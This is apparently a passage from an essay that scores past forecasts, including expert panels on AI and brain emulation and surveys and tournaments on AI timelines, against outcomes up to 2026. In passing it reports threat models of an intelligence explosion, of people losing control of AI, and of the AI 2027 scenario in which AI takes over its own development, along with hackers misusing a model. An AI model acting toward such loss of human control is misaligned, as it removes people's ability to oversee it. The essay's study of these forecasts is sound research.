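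Another widely repeated claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued in 2022 that much of this gap may come from how the two groups' forecasts were combined, since the analysts used a prediction market. The tournament is strong evidence that selection, training, teamwork and good averaging improve short-range forecasts, but weaker evidence that outsiders beat specialists.

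Most of the questions closed within six months because the tournament needed scores quickly, and a forecast about 2040 cannot be scored until 2040. IARPA used the scores to compare the teams each year. The project needed them even sooner, since it could identify superforecasters and weight people by their record only after many questions had closed. A later IARPA contest had the same limit. Under its rules on HeroX, a website for prize competitions, questions would run from "a day to many months".

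### A market for science and technology

The tournament's questions were mostly about politics and economics, so IARPA paid for a separate contest on science and technology, called SciCast. George Mason University ran it from 2013 to 2015 as a prediction market open to anyone. It followed the university's market on world events, as the economist Robin Hanson, who co-designed SciCast, explains in *Announcing* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that the market had more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and around 200 forecasts a day.

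Users traded with an automated market maker instead of with each other. Anyone who disagreed with the current probability *p* could move it to a new value *x*. The user's points changed by *b* × ln(*x*/*p*) if the event happened and by *b* × ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)) if it did not, where *b* is a constant. A user who raised the probability gained points if the event happened and lost points if it did not.

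Suppose *b* is 100 and a user moves a forecast from 50% to 70%. The user gains about 34 points if the event happens and loses about 51 if it does not. A user who thinks the probability is 70% expects to gain about 8 points from the move, while one who thinks it is 50% expects to lose about 9. The rule is proper, like the Brier score.

Most users played only for points. Forecasting rose sharply when the organisers paid small sums for activity, but badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The organisers then began testing accuracy prizes of $2,250 for each of the top 15 users and $225 for each of the next 135.

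IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* states that independent testers found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks. The 40% figure is for the best comparison, not the typical one, and the sheet doesn't name the benchmarks. IARPA also funded SciCast.

Some of the questions show how hard it is to write good forecasting questions about technology. One asked what the consumer version of Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, would cost, but Google never released one. According to George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014), the market gave slightly more than a 50% chance that Amazon would use drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017. Laskey and colleagues instead describe the question as whether Amazon would deliver its first package by drone by then. Amazon made a trial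 delivery to a customer in England in December 2016 but didn't start a regular American service until 2022, so it met the deadline for a first delivery but arguably not for commercial delivery. SciCast closed before the question could be settled, so its users never learned the answer.

### How little anyone knows about long-range accuracy

In 2019 Muehlhauser argued from these problems that people know very little about how accurate forecasts are beyond ten years. Old forecasts are often vague, seldom contain probabilities, and usually have no baseline. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to score them. The bulk studies also did not assign methods at random. Tournaments avoid most of these faults, but their questions cover only short periods. Muehlhauser knew of no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all the faults.

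This argument concerns missing evidence and doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails. Tetlock has come closer to saying that it does, writing that nobody has shown any ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. In his research before the tournament, published in 2005, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Muehlhauser looked at the figures and found a smaller fall than he had expected. Few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and none of the 25-year ones had.

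Data from the Good Judgment Project suggest that forecasters' ability matters too. In a note to the article, Open Philanthropy shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions at different times before the closing date. About 375 days out, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were roughly as accurate as they were 125 days out. Their skill might therefore fade slowly over longer periods, but extending a one-year curve to twenty years is speculative.

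Some readers thought Muehlhauser's question was too broad. One commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that long-range forecasting is trivially possible on some subjects and trivially impossible on others. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead, for example, but nobody can name the winner of an election in 2060. The objection is fair, and it is more useful to ask where new technologies fall between these extremes. The bulk studies suggest that steadily improving technologies are fairly predictable, while inventions that depend on solving an open problem are not.

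Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used records from public forecasting websites to compare accuracy over different periods, but could draw only limited conclusions. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues provided better evidence by scoring forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The nuclear result is encouraging for technical experts, but they only had to judge who would build a weapon that had already existed for more than forty years by 1988.

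Splitting a long forecast into checkpoints allows parts of it to be tested sooner. New Space Economy suggests that anyone forecasting a capability for 2040 should state what should be observable by 2028, 2032 and 2036, and revise the forecast if those signs don't appear. Organisers could score each checkpoint as an ordinary tournament question, but they would not yet know whether the people who do best on the checkpoints will also be right about 2040. The organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risk faced the same difficulty.

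## Expert panels on AI and brain emulation, 2007 to 2021

Tournaments covered only short periods, so anyone who wanted to know about human-level AI or brain emulation still had to ask a group of invited experts. Four such projects published reports between 2008 and 2021. These groups mostly wrote prose and seldom gave dates for what they expected, while surveys of AI researchers in the same years did collect dates.

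### A roadmap for copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in such detail that a computer model built from the scan behaves as the brain did. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, held a two-day workshop on it. The event notice, the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), describes emulation as a formidable problem that "could, it would seem, be achieved by extrapolations of current technology". The organisers invited neuroscientists and specialists in brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. According to the Alignment Forum, they kept philosophy and the effects on society off the agenda.

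Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, names thirteen participants who contributed to the report. Several already worked on preserving or emulating brains, so the group was friendly to the idea.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) described eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain, from whole regions down to quantum effects. In an informal poll, most participants thought it would be enough to model individual neurons with their electrical and perhaps chemical behaviour. The report also recorded the minority views: two participants were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need to include protein complexes inside the cells.

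| Step | What Sandberg and Bostrom expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Detail of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, a modest improvement in microscopes | Reached; in 2024 a Harvard and Google team published a finer scan of a cubic millimetre of human brain |
| Tracing the wiring | A harder problem of automation | Solved for small brains; in 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons |
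| Working out what each cell does from its image | A major research effort | Partly done; a 2024 model built from the fly's wiring correctly predicted some neurons involved in feeding and grooming |
| Computing power for a network of firing neurons | 10¹⁸ operations a second by about 2019 | The Frontier supercomputer officially reached this in 2022 |
| Working emulations | A worm first, then insects, small mammals and people | By late 2025 nobody had reproduced the full behaviour of even the worm, which has 302 neurons |

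Only the computing forecasts had dates, and only one demanding date has passed. That forecast was off by about three years over an eleven-year span, at the edge of the 30% margin that Mullins allowed. The forecast about microscopes was good. However, the human sample is only about a millionth of a brain, so the volume researchers can map would have to double twenty times to cover a whole one. At one doubling every two years, that would take forty years.

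Sandberg and Bostrom identified the problem of inferring a cell's function from its image, which researchers still have not solved. They also warned that their estimates would fail if neurons needed more detailed models. Nobody can tell whether their main claim is right, because they gave no date for a human emulation. Carboncopies says that much has changed since 2008 and that a group is preparing a new roadmap.

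### Asilomar again, in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of 25 people to consider AI's long-term future. Three groups worked by email and phone, one on control, one on near-term problems, and one on ethics and law. The panel met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen to recall the 1975 conference there on the risks of recombinant DNA.

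The chairs' interim findings, published in August 2009 as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panel was equally sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One group suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The report gives no probabilities or dates, so none of its claims can be checked.

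The panel had discussed dates, though. *Smart machines* (Campbell 2009), a *New Scientist* article, reports what members told a conference that July. They agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Horvitz and Selman left out both the agreement and the range. An official who knew that one member thought human-level AI might arrive by 2029 would have read "low likelihood" more carefully.

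As one sign of dissent, the chairs reported that some panelists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely its different versions were. The chairs didn't say how many panelists or which ones. AAAI's web page about the panel still has only a report from the chairs, not a final one from the panel.

Nearly all the members of the AAAI panel were AI researchers. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from the small field of machine ethics had taken part. The panel also did not include the writers whose ideas it was assessing, such as Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge. Horvitz told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that, given the growing public concern, the field would sooner or later have had to make some statement. The panel was therefore partly a response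 to public alarm. Bill Hibbard's *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* quotes its advice on reassuring the public as an example of experts soothing people's fears.

No intelligence explosion had happened by December 2026, so the panel's scepticism has not been proved wrong. But Campbell reports that the members were sceptical partly because no existing project could lead to systems that improved themselves. That reason no longer holds, because AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors.

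The panel did better on crime. Horvitz and Selman wrote that criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI to study people and then attack them secretly, although neither author knew of such a case. According to The New York Times, members also asked what a criminal could do with a machine that imitated a human voice. In 2019 thieves used a cloned voice to trick a British energy company into paying about €220,000.

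In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the meeting, the Cornell computer scientist Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the subject needed careful study but not urgent action. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. He attributed this progress to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a great deal of data, and wrote that the advance "was not anticipated/predicted" because many researchers had given up on neural networks.

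In the summer of 2009 one of the panelists, Andrew Ng, and two colleagues published a way to train large neural networks much faster on graphics chips. The panel therefore had access to relevant evidence, but the chairs' summary describes only steady progress that researchers found somewhat disappointing. A list of what each member thought might speed up the field could have included this method.

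### Life in 2030

Horvitz concluded that a single study could not settle so many questions. His *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how he persuaded Stanford University to host a new panel every five years for a century, in a study known as AI100. The first panel had 17 members, was chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, and considered life in a typical North American city in 2030.

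The two reports are not independent, because five of the 17 people had been on the 2009 panel, as had four of the seven committee members who appointed them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the AI100 panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. No catastrophe has followed, but the panel put no dates on "imminent" or "near future", so its claims can't be checked. Expert concern grew quickly afterwards, and in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

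Elsewhere the panel went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible. It gave no argument for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the unanimous view in 2009 that human-level AI was possible in principle.

The panel also wrote that no general-purpose AI existed, and that each application needed years of specialised research. This was true in 2016. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions without being built for any of those tasks.

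The forecasts for particular sectors are easier to check. At least eight have both a date and something an outsider could look for.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars widely adopted (repeated from a press report) | 2020 | Wrong |
| Self-driving vehicles make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete | 2030 | Very unlikely; driverless taxis carry passengers in some American cities, but the traffic jams remain |
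| Robots that handle objects become useful in the home | About 2025 | Late; in October 2025 the company 1X took orders for a household robot but planned to have people steer it through unfamiliar tasks |
| Police and other security agencies rely heavily on AI, including to predict crime | 2030 | Mixed; cameras and drones have spread, but Los Angeles police dropped a well-known crime prediction program in 2020 |
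| Flying quadcopters do not become a common way to travel | 2030 | Right so far |
| Radiology is probably not fully automated, but software sorts and double-checks scans | 2030 | Right so far |
| Computers do not fully replace human teachers | 2030 | Right so far |
| AI does not replace all human jobs within a single generation | About 2040 | Too early to say |

In half of these forecasts, the panel predicted that something wouldn't happen, and none of those has failed. These were safe predictions, because changes that would transform a whole city rarely happen within fifteen years. The four forecasts that something would happen have done much worse, and three of them depended on vehicles or robots working reliably among people. The panel had warned that reliable hardware is difficult to build.

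The biggest change came in software. The panel correctly expected people to talk to machines in increasingly natural conversation, and real-time translation to arrive soon. It also expected people to concentrate on things machines did less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression", but language models now do a great deal of both. It expected older forms of AI to return as researchers found the limits of deep learning. The leading systems have instead been ever larger neural networks, although their builders have added older tools such as search.

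The panel expected AI to advance "gradually—not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", but said that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data could occasionally produce "game-changing applications". This fairly describes how ChatGPT came about, since OpenAI built it by enlarging and refining earlier models. The panel understood this process but didn't consider what it might lead to by 2030.

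One reason was the scope of the study. The committee asked how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, and the panel narrowed this to eight areas, such as transport, health care and entertainment, which encouraged members to extrapolate from existing products. Another reason was the panel's membership. Stone (2018) acknowledges in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society* that a compressed schedule left the panel less varied in geography and field than the organisers wanted. The members drafted the report in online sessions and settled its main messages at one meeting in person.

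The report presents most points as the view of the whole panel, so readers can't see who disagreed. Rodney Brooks, a panel member, published his own dated predictions about driverless cars sixteen months later. They were far more cautious than the panel's statement that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace".

### The second panel and its successor

The next panel's report, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), came out that September. The panel's members describe their point of view as an insider's. They wrote that machine-learning methods were "still far from producing fully general AI systems", but also described important progress towards more general ones. According to Brown University's summary (2021), the dangers they thought most urgent included algorithms that discriminate and people who use AI to deceive.

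Those dangers were real, and deception has since become much easier. The judgement about general systems has held up less well, though it has no date or test, and someone could still defend it by setting a high enough standard for "fully general". But a government that took "still far" to mean it had plenty of time would have been badly prepared for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released fourteen months later.

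The third panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge, in effect reviewed that judgement in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes the five years the new report covers as the period when generative AI went from a research preview to daily use by a substantial share of the world's population. A notice from the same institute says generative AI has outrun "both expectations and governance".

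The third report also contains a new judgement of the same kind. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel concluded that scaling, or improving models by making them larger and training them on more data, is hitting its limits. The fourth panel could check this more easily if someone now specified which measure should stop improving, and by when.

### Attacks within five years

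In February 2017 Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge ran a two-day workshop in Oxford on the misuse of AI. A year later Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They expected attacks to be "especially effective, finely targeted, difficult to attribute".

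*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes about twenty kinds of attack on computers, people and politics that could happen within five years, by February 2023. It presents them as plausible, not certain, so an attack that never happened doesn't prove the report wrong. The table lists six of the clearest.

| Attack | What happened | Within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with a synthetic voice | The British energy company fraud of 2019 | Yes |
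| Fabricated video of a political leader | In March 2022 a crude fake showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender | Yes |
| Automated surveillance to suppress dissent | China was already doing this in Xinjiang when the report came out | Yes |
| Personalised phishing messages written by AI | Criminals were selling chatbots for this by July 2023 | Just missed |
| AI that does most of the work of hacking | In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model against about thirty organisations | No, about three years late |
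| Terrorist attacks with self-guided drone swarms or driverless vehicles | No well-documented case, although armies in Ukraine use drones that guide themselves to a target | No |

This is the best record of the four projects. Three of the six attacks had appeared by the deadline, and two more came later. The expectation that AI attacks would be hard to trace looks weaker. AI companies have linked several campaigns to particular governments, partly because the attackers used the companies' own services.

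The workshop's mix of AI researchers and specialists in computer security, drones and politics probably helped, because it combined knowledge of what the technology could do with knowledge of what attackers wanted. The short horizon helped even more, because the experts were judging how soon others would use techniques that they had already seen working. AI researchers in 1973, by contrast, had tried to predict when products that depended on unsolved problems would arrive.

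*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges in its conclusion that there "remain many disagreements between the co-authors", but it doesn't identify the disputed claims. Acknowledging the disagreements was more useful than omitting them, but readers still can't tell which of the twenty attacks to doubt.

The workshop concentrated on fake videos as a tool for propaganda. Its main omission was their use to make pornography of people without their consent, which accounted for 96% of the fake videos that the company Deeptrace found online in 2019. The workshop would probably have given this more weight if it had included people who work with victims of online abuse.

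### Whether these were forecasts at all

The panels could be defended with the argument Cuhls made about Japan's surveys, that the experts wanted to decide what to study next, so checking their predictions misses the point. This defense fits the brain emulation roadmap best. Sandberg and Bostrom mainly set out which problems researchers would have to solve, and their list still holds up.

The defence is weaker for the other three projects, because they set out to make predictions. AAAI's instructions to its panel included "making predictions about outcomes". The AI100 committee hoped that its first report would be "useful for both its failures and successes in accurately predicting" AI's path. The subtitle of the 2018 report begins with "Forecasting".

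Priorities also depend on forecasts. The 2009 panel recommended research on checking how complex systems behave, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on defences against AI-assisted crime. These were good choices, and researchers work on all three today. But the panel also made it a priority to reassure the public about radical outcomes, and that advice rested entirely on a forecast that no one had written down in a testable form.

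The 2018 report gave useful advice even though the timing of its forecasts was off. Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers assess the risk of misuse before publishing and consider releasing some work in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Brundage and two of his coauthors then worked, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Fraudsters' chatbots appeared less than four years after the full release.

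## AI forecasts from surveys and tournaments, checked in 2025 and 2026

Surveys and tournaments collect dates and probabilities, unlike most of the invited panels on AI. Enough of these forecasts came due in 2025 and 2026 to compare them with what happened.

### A tournament about threats to humanity

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the rest of the century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers paid bonuses to participants who gave persuasive reasons for their forecasts and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The institute is testing whether people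 with these two skills also make more reliable long-range forecasts.

The median specialist gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds during four months of argument.

These figures may not represent specialists in general. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of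 percentages.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the questions. Four were about AI benchmarks, and for these the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result. The table adds Brier scores, treating each result as an event that happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Their Brier score | Specialists | Their Brier score |
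|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

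For the Olympiad, a contest for school students, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the specialists' is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50%. The specialists thought the result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two scores are close because the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Under SciCast's logarithmic rule, with *b* set at 100, moving the forecast from 2.3% to 8.6% would have earned about 132 points. The four results aren't independent, since all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, but both groups clearly underestimated that improvement.

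Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. They removed 0.01 million. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI and further off on climate technology. Wiser's wind specialists had overestimated costs, but the wind industry had been growing for decades, while renewable hydrogen and carbon removal had hardly begun to expand.

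Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual participants did no better than two simple baselines, assuming no change and extrapolating the trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly, which favors these baselines.

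The institute had also hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose view of 2100 to trust, but it found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. With only 38 questions, luck probably accounts for much of anyone's rank, so the institute could have missed a weak relationship. The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

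### Asking thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, was the largest of its kind at the time. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task, and when they would be able to do every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows when respondents, taken together, thought each had an even chance of being possible.

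| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, because an occupation consists of tasks, but the answers differ by about 70 years. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The forecast date for all tasks moved by only one year from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out.

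The form of the question mattered almost as much. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance within a fixed number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the raw 2023 answers about when AI could do all tasks. Researchers asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 20. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years.

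Each respondent gave three points, so the analysts also had to fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves. Adamczewski merged the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. A government could therefore take 2047, 2073 or 2116 from the same questionnaire. Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year, which seems right, and thinks reports should show how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% by 2048.

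Nobody can check those dates yet, but some of the narrower forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to translate languages as well as a fluent amateur by 2024 and to write good high-school essays by 2026. Language models could do both by about 2023, so those forecasts were fairly accurate but slightly late. Yet in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks on the original list.

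The mathematics forecast was much less accurate. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Even under Mullins's generous 30% rule, a solution before 2045 would have been too early for the forecast to count as a success.

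AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the surveys against what it calls misconceptions about their methods. But a larger or better-chosen sample would probably not have prevented this error, because the respondents were already the right people by any ordinary standard.

### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month. The institute chose 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers whom officials would be likely to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

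The table shows median forecasts that actual results have already passed or nearly reached. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. The time horizon, measured by the research group METR, is the length of software tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. Annualised revenue is current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve.

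| Question | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Experts | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest time horizon | Experts | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help | Most panellists | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
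| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The coding result in the first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The hard set had only 15 problems, so the result is less dramatic than it looks. A forecast of 14% meant about two problems. The best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so one good model was enough to beat the forecast.

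A table like this is also biased toward forecasts that were too low. If a figure can only rise, a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low in 2026, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030. Only the forecast about work had reached its target date. The table is good evidence that these particular forecasts underestimated progress, but it can't show how often the panel overestimated it.

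In late summer 2025, the 277 experts surveyed for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts as a yes, their Brier score is 0.16. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, for a score of 0.04 or better, and the most sceptical quarter gave 30% or less, for 0.49 or worse. The scores don't reflect that the solution came in 2026, 14 years before the deadline, and an official who read the forecast would probably not have prepared for one that early.

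In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to matter more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters changed their forecasts more. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

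The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered possible benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Only one of those futures can happen, so nobody will be able to check the difference in deaths between them, which is what a health ministry would most want to know.

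### The misreported 23%

The first version of LEAP's report misdescribed its best-known number. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would, for example, outdo any human software engineer. The average expert had actually forecast that 23% of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality.

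An expected share of panellists differs from a probability. Someone who is almost certain that 30% of panellists will choose a scenario and someone who thinks 30% is only slightly more likely than the alternatives would both answer 30%. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may put the candidate's chance of winning at 90%. The original wording also left out that panellists were choosing the closest of three scenarios, not saying that everything in the description would have happened.

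Readers pointed this out within days of the report's release in November 2025, and the institute corrected the text. The mistake was easy to find because the report printed the exact question, whereas most workshop reports have no such question to print. The report also contains another 23% figure, which is correct: the share of experts who expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI reached that score more than four years before the deadline.

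### A small risk that nobody can check

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of AI and biological risk in which 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems.

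These figures are hard to test by waiting. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3%, and at 1.5% it is about 14%, so ten years without one would be likely under either estimate. The forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to test. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so on a written test in April 2025. The condition for the higher estimate was therefore met early, but the estimate itself remained untested, because a written test doesn't show that a novice could make a virus.

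### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Some of the best forecasts for 2025 came from volunteers. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked readers to predict AI progress in 2025. After filtering, the survey had 421 respondents (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most worked or studied in AI but had little experience, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped check the results.

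| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

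Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, which is impressive given how much the scores changed. However, OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to about 72%, so people who answered late had an easier task.

The volunteers did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was actually $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

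They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for computer security, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a more extreme forecast, *AI 2027*. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the story, compared its figures with reality and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%.

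OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5%, whereas in the story it rose from 72% to 85%.

The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the comparisons. Averaging within each category first gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while averaging all the predictions directly gave 75%. They preferred the lower result, though it was less favorable to their own story, and published the full list of predictions. A story can't be scored like a set of probabilities. This one described the course of events its authors thought most likely, though they expected that AI would probably take longer.

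### Who was too slow

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and later joined LEAP. He compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic. He wrote that anyone who read "six months" in the company heads' forecasts as six to 18 months would have done quite well.

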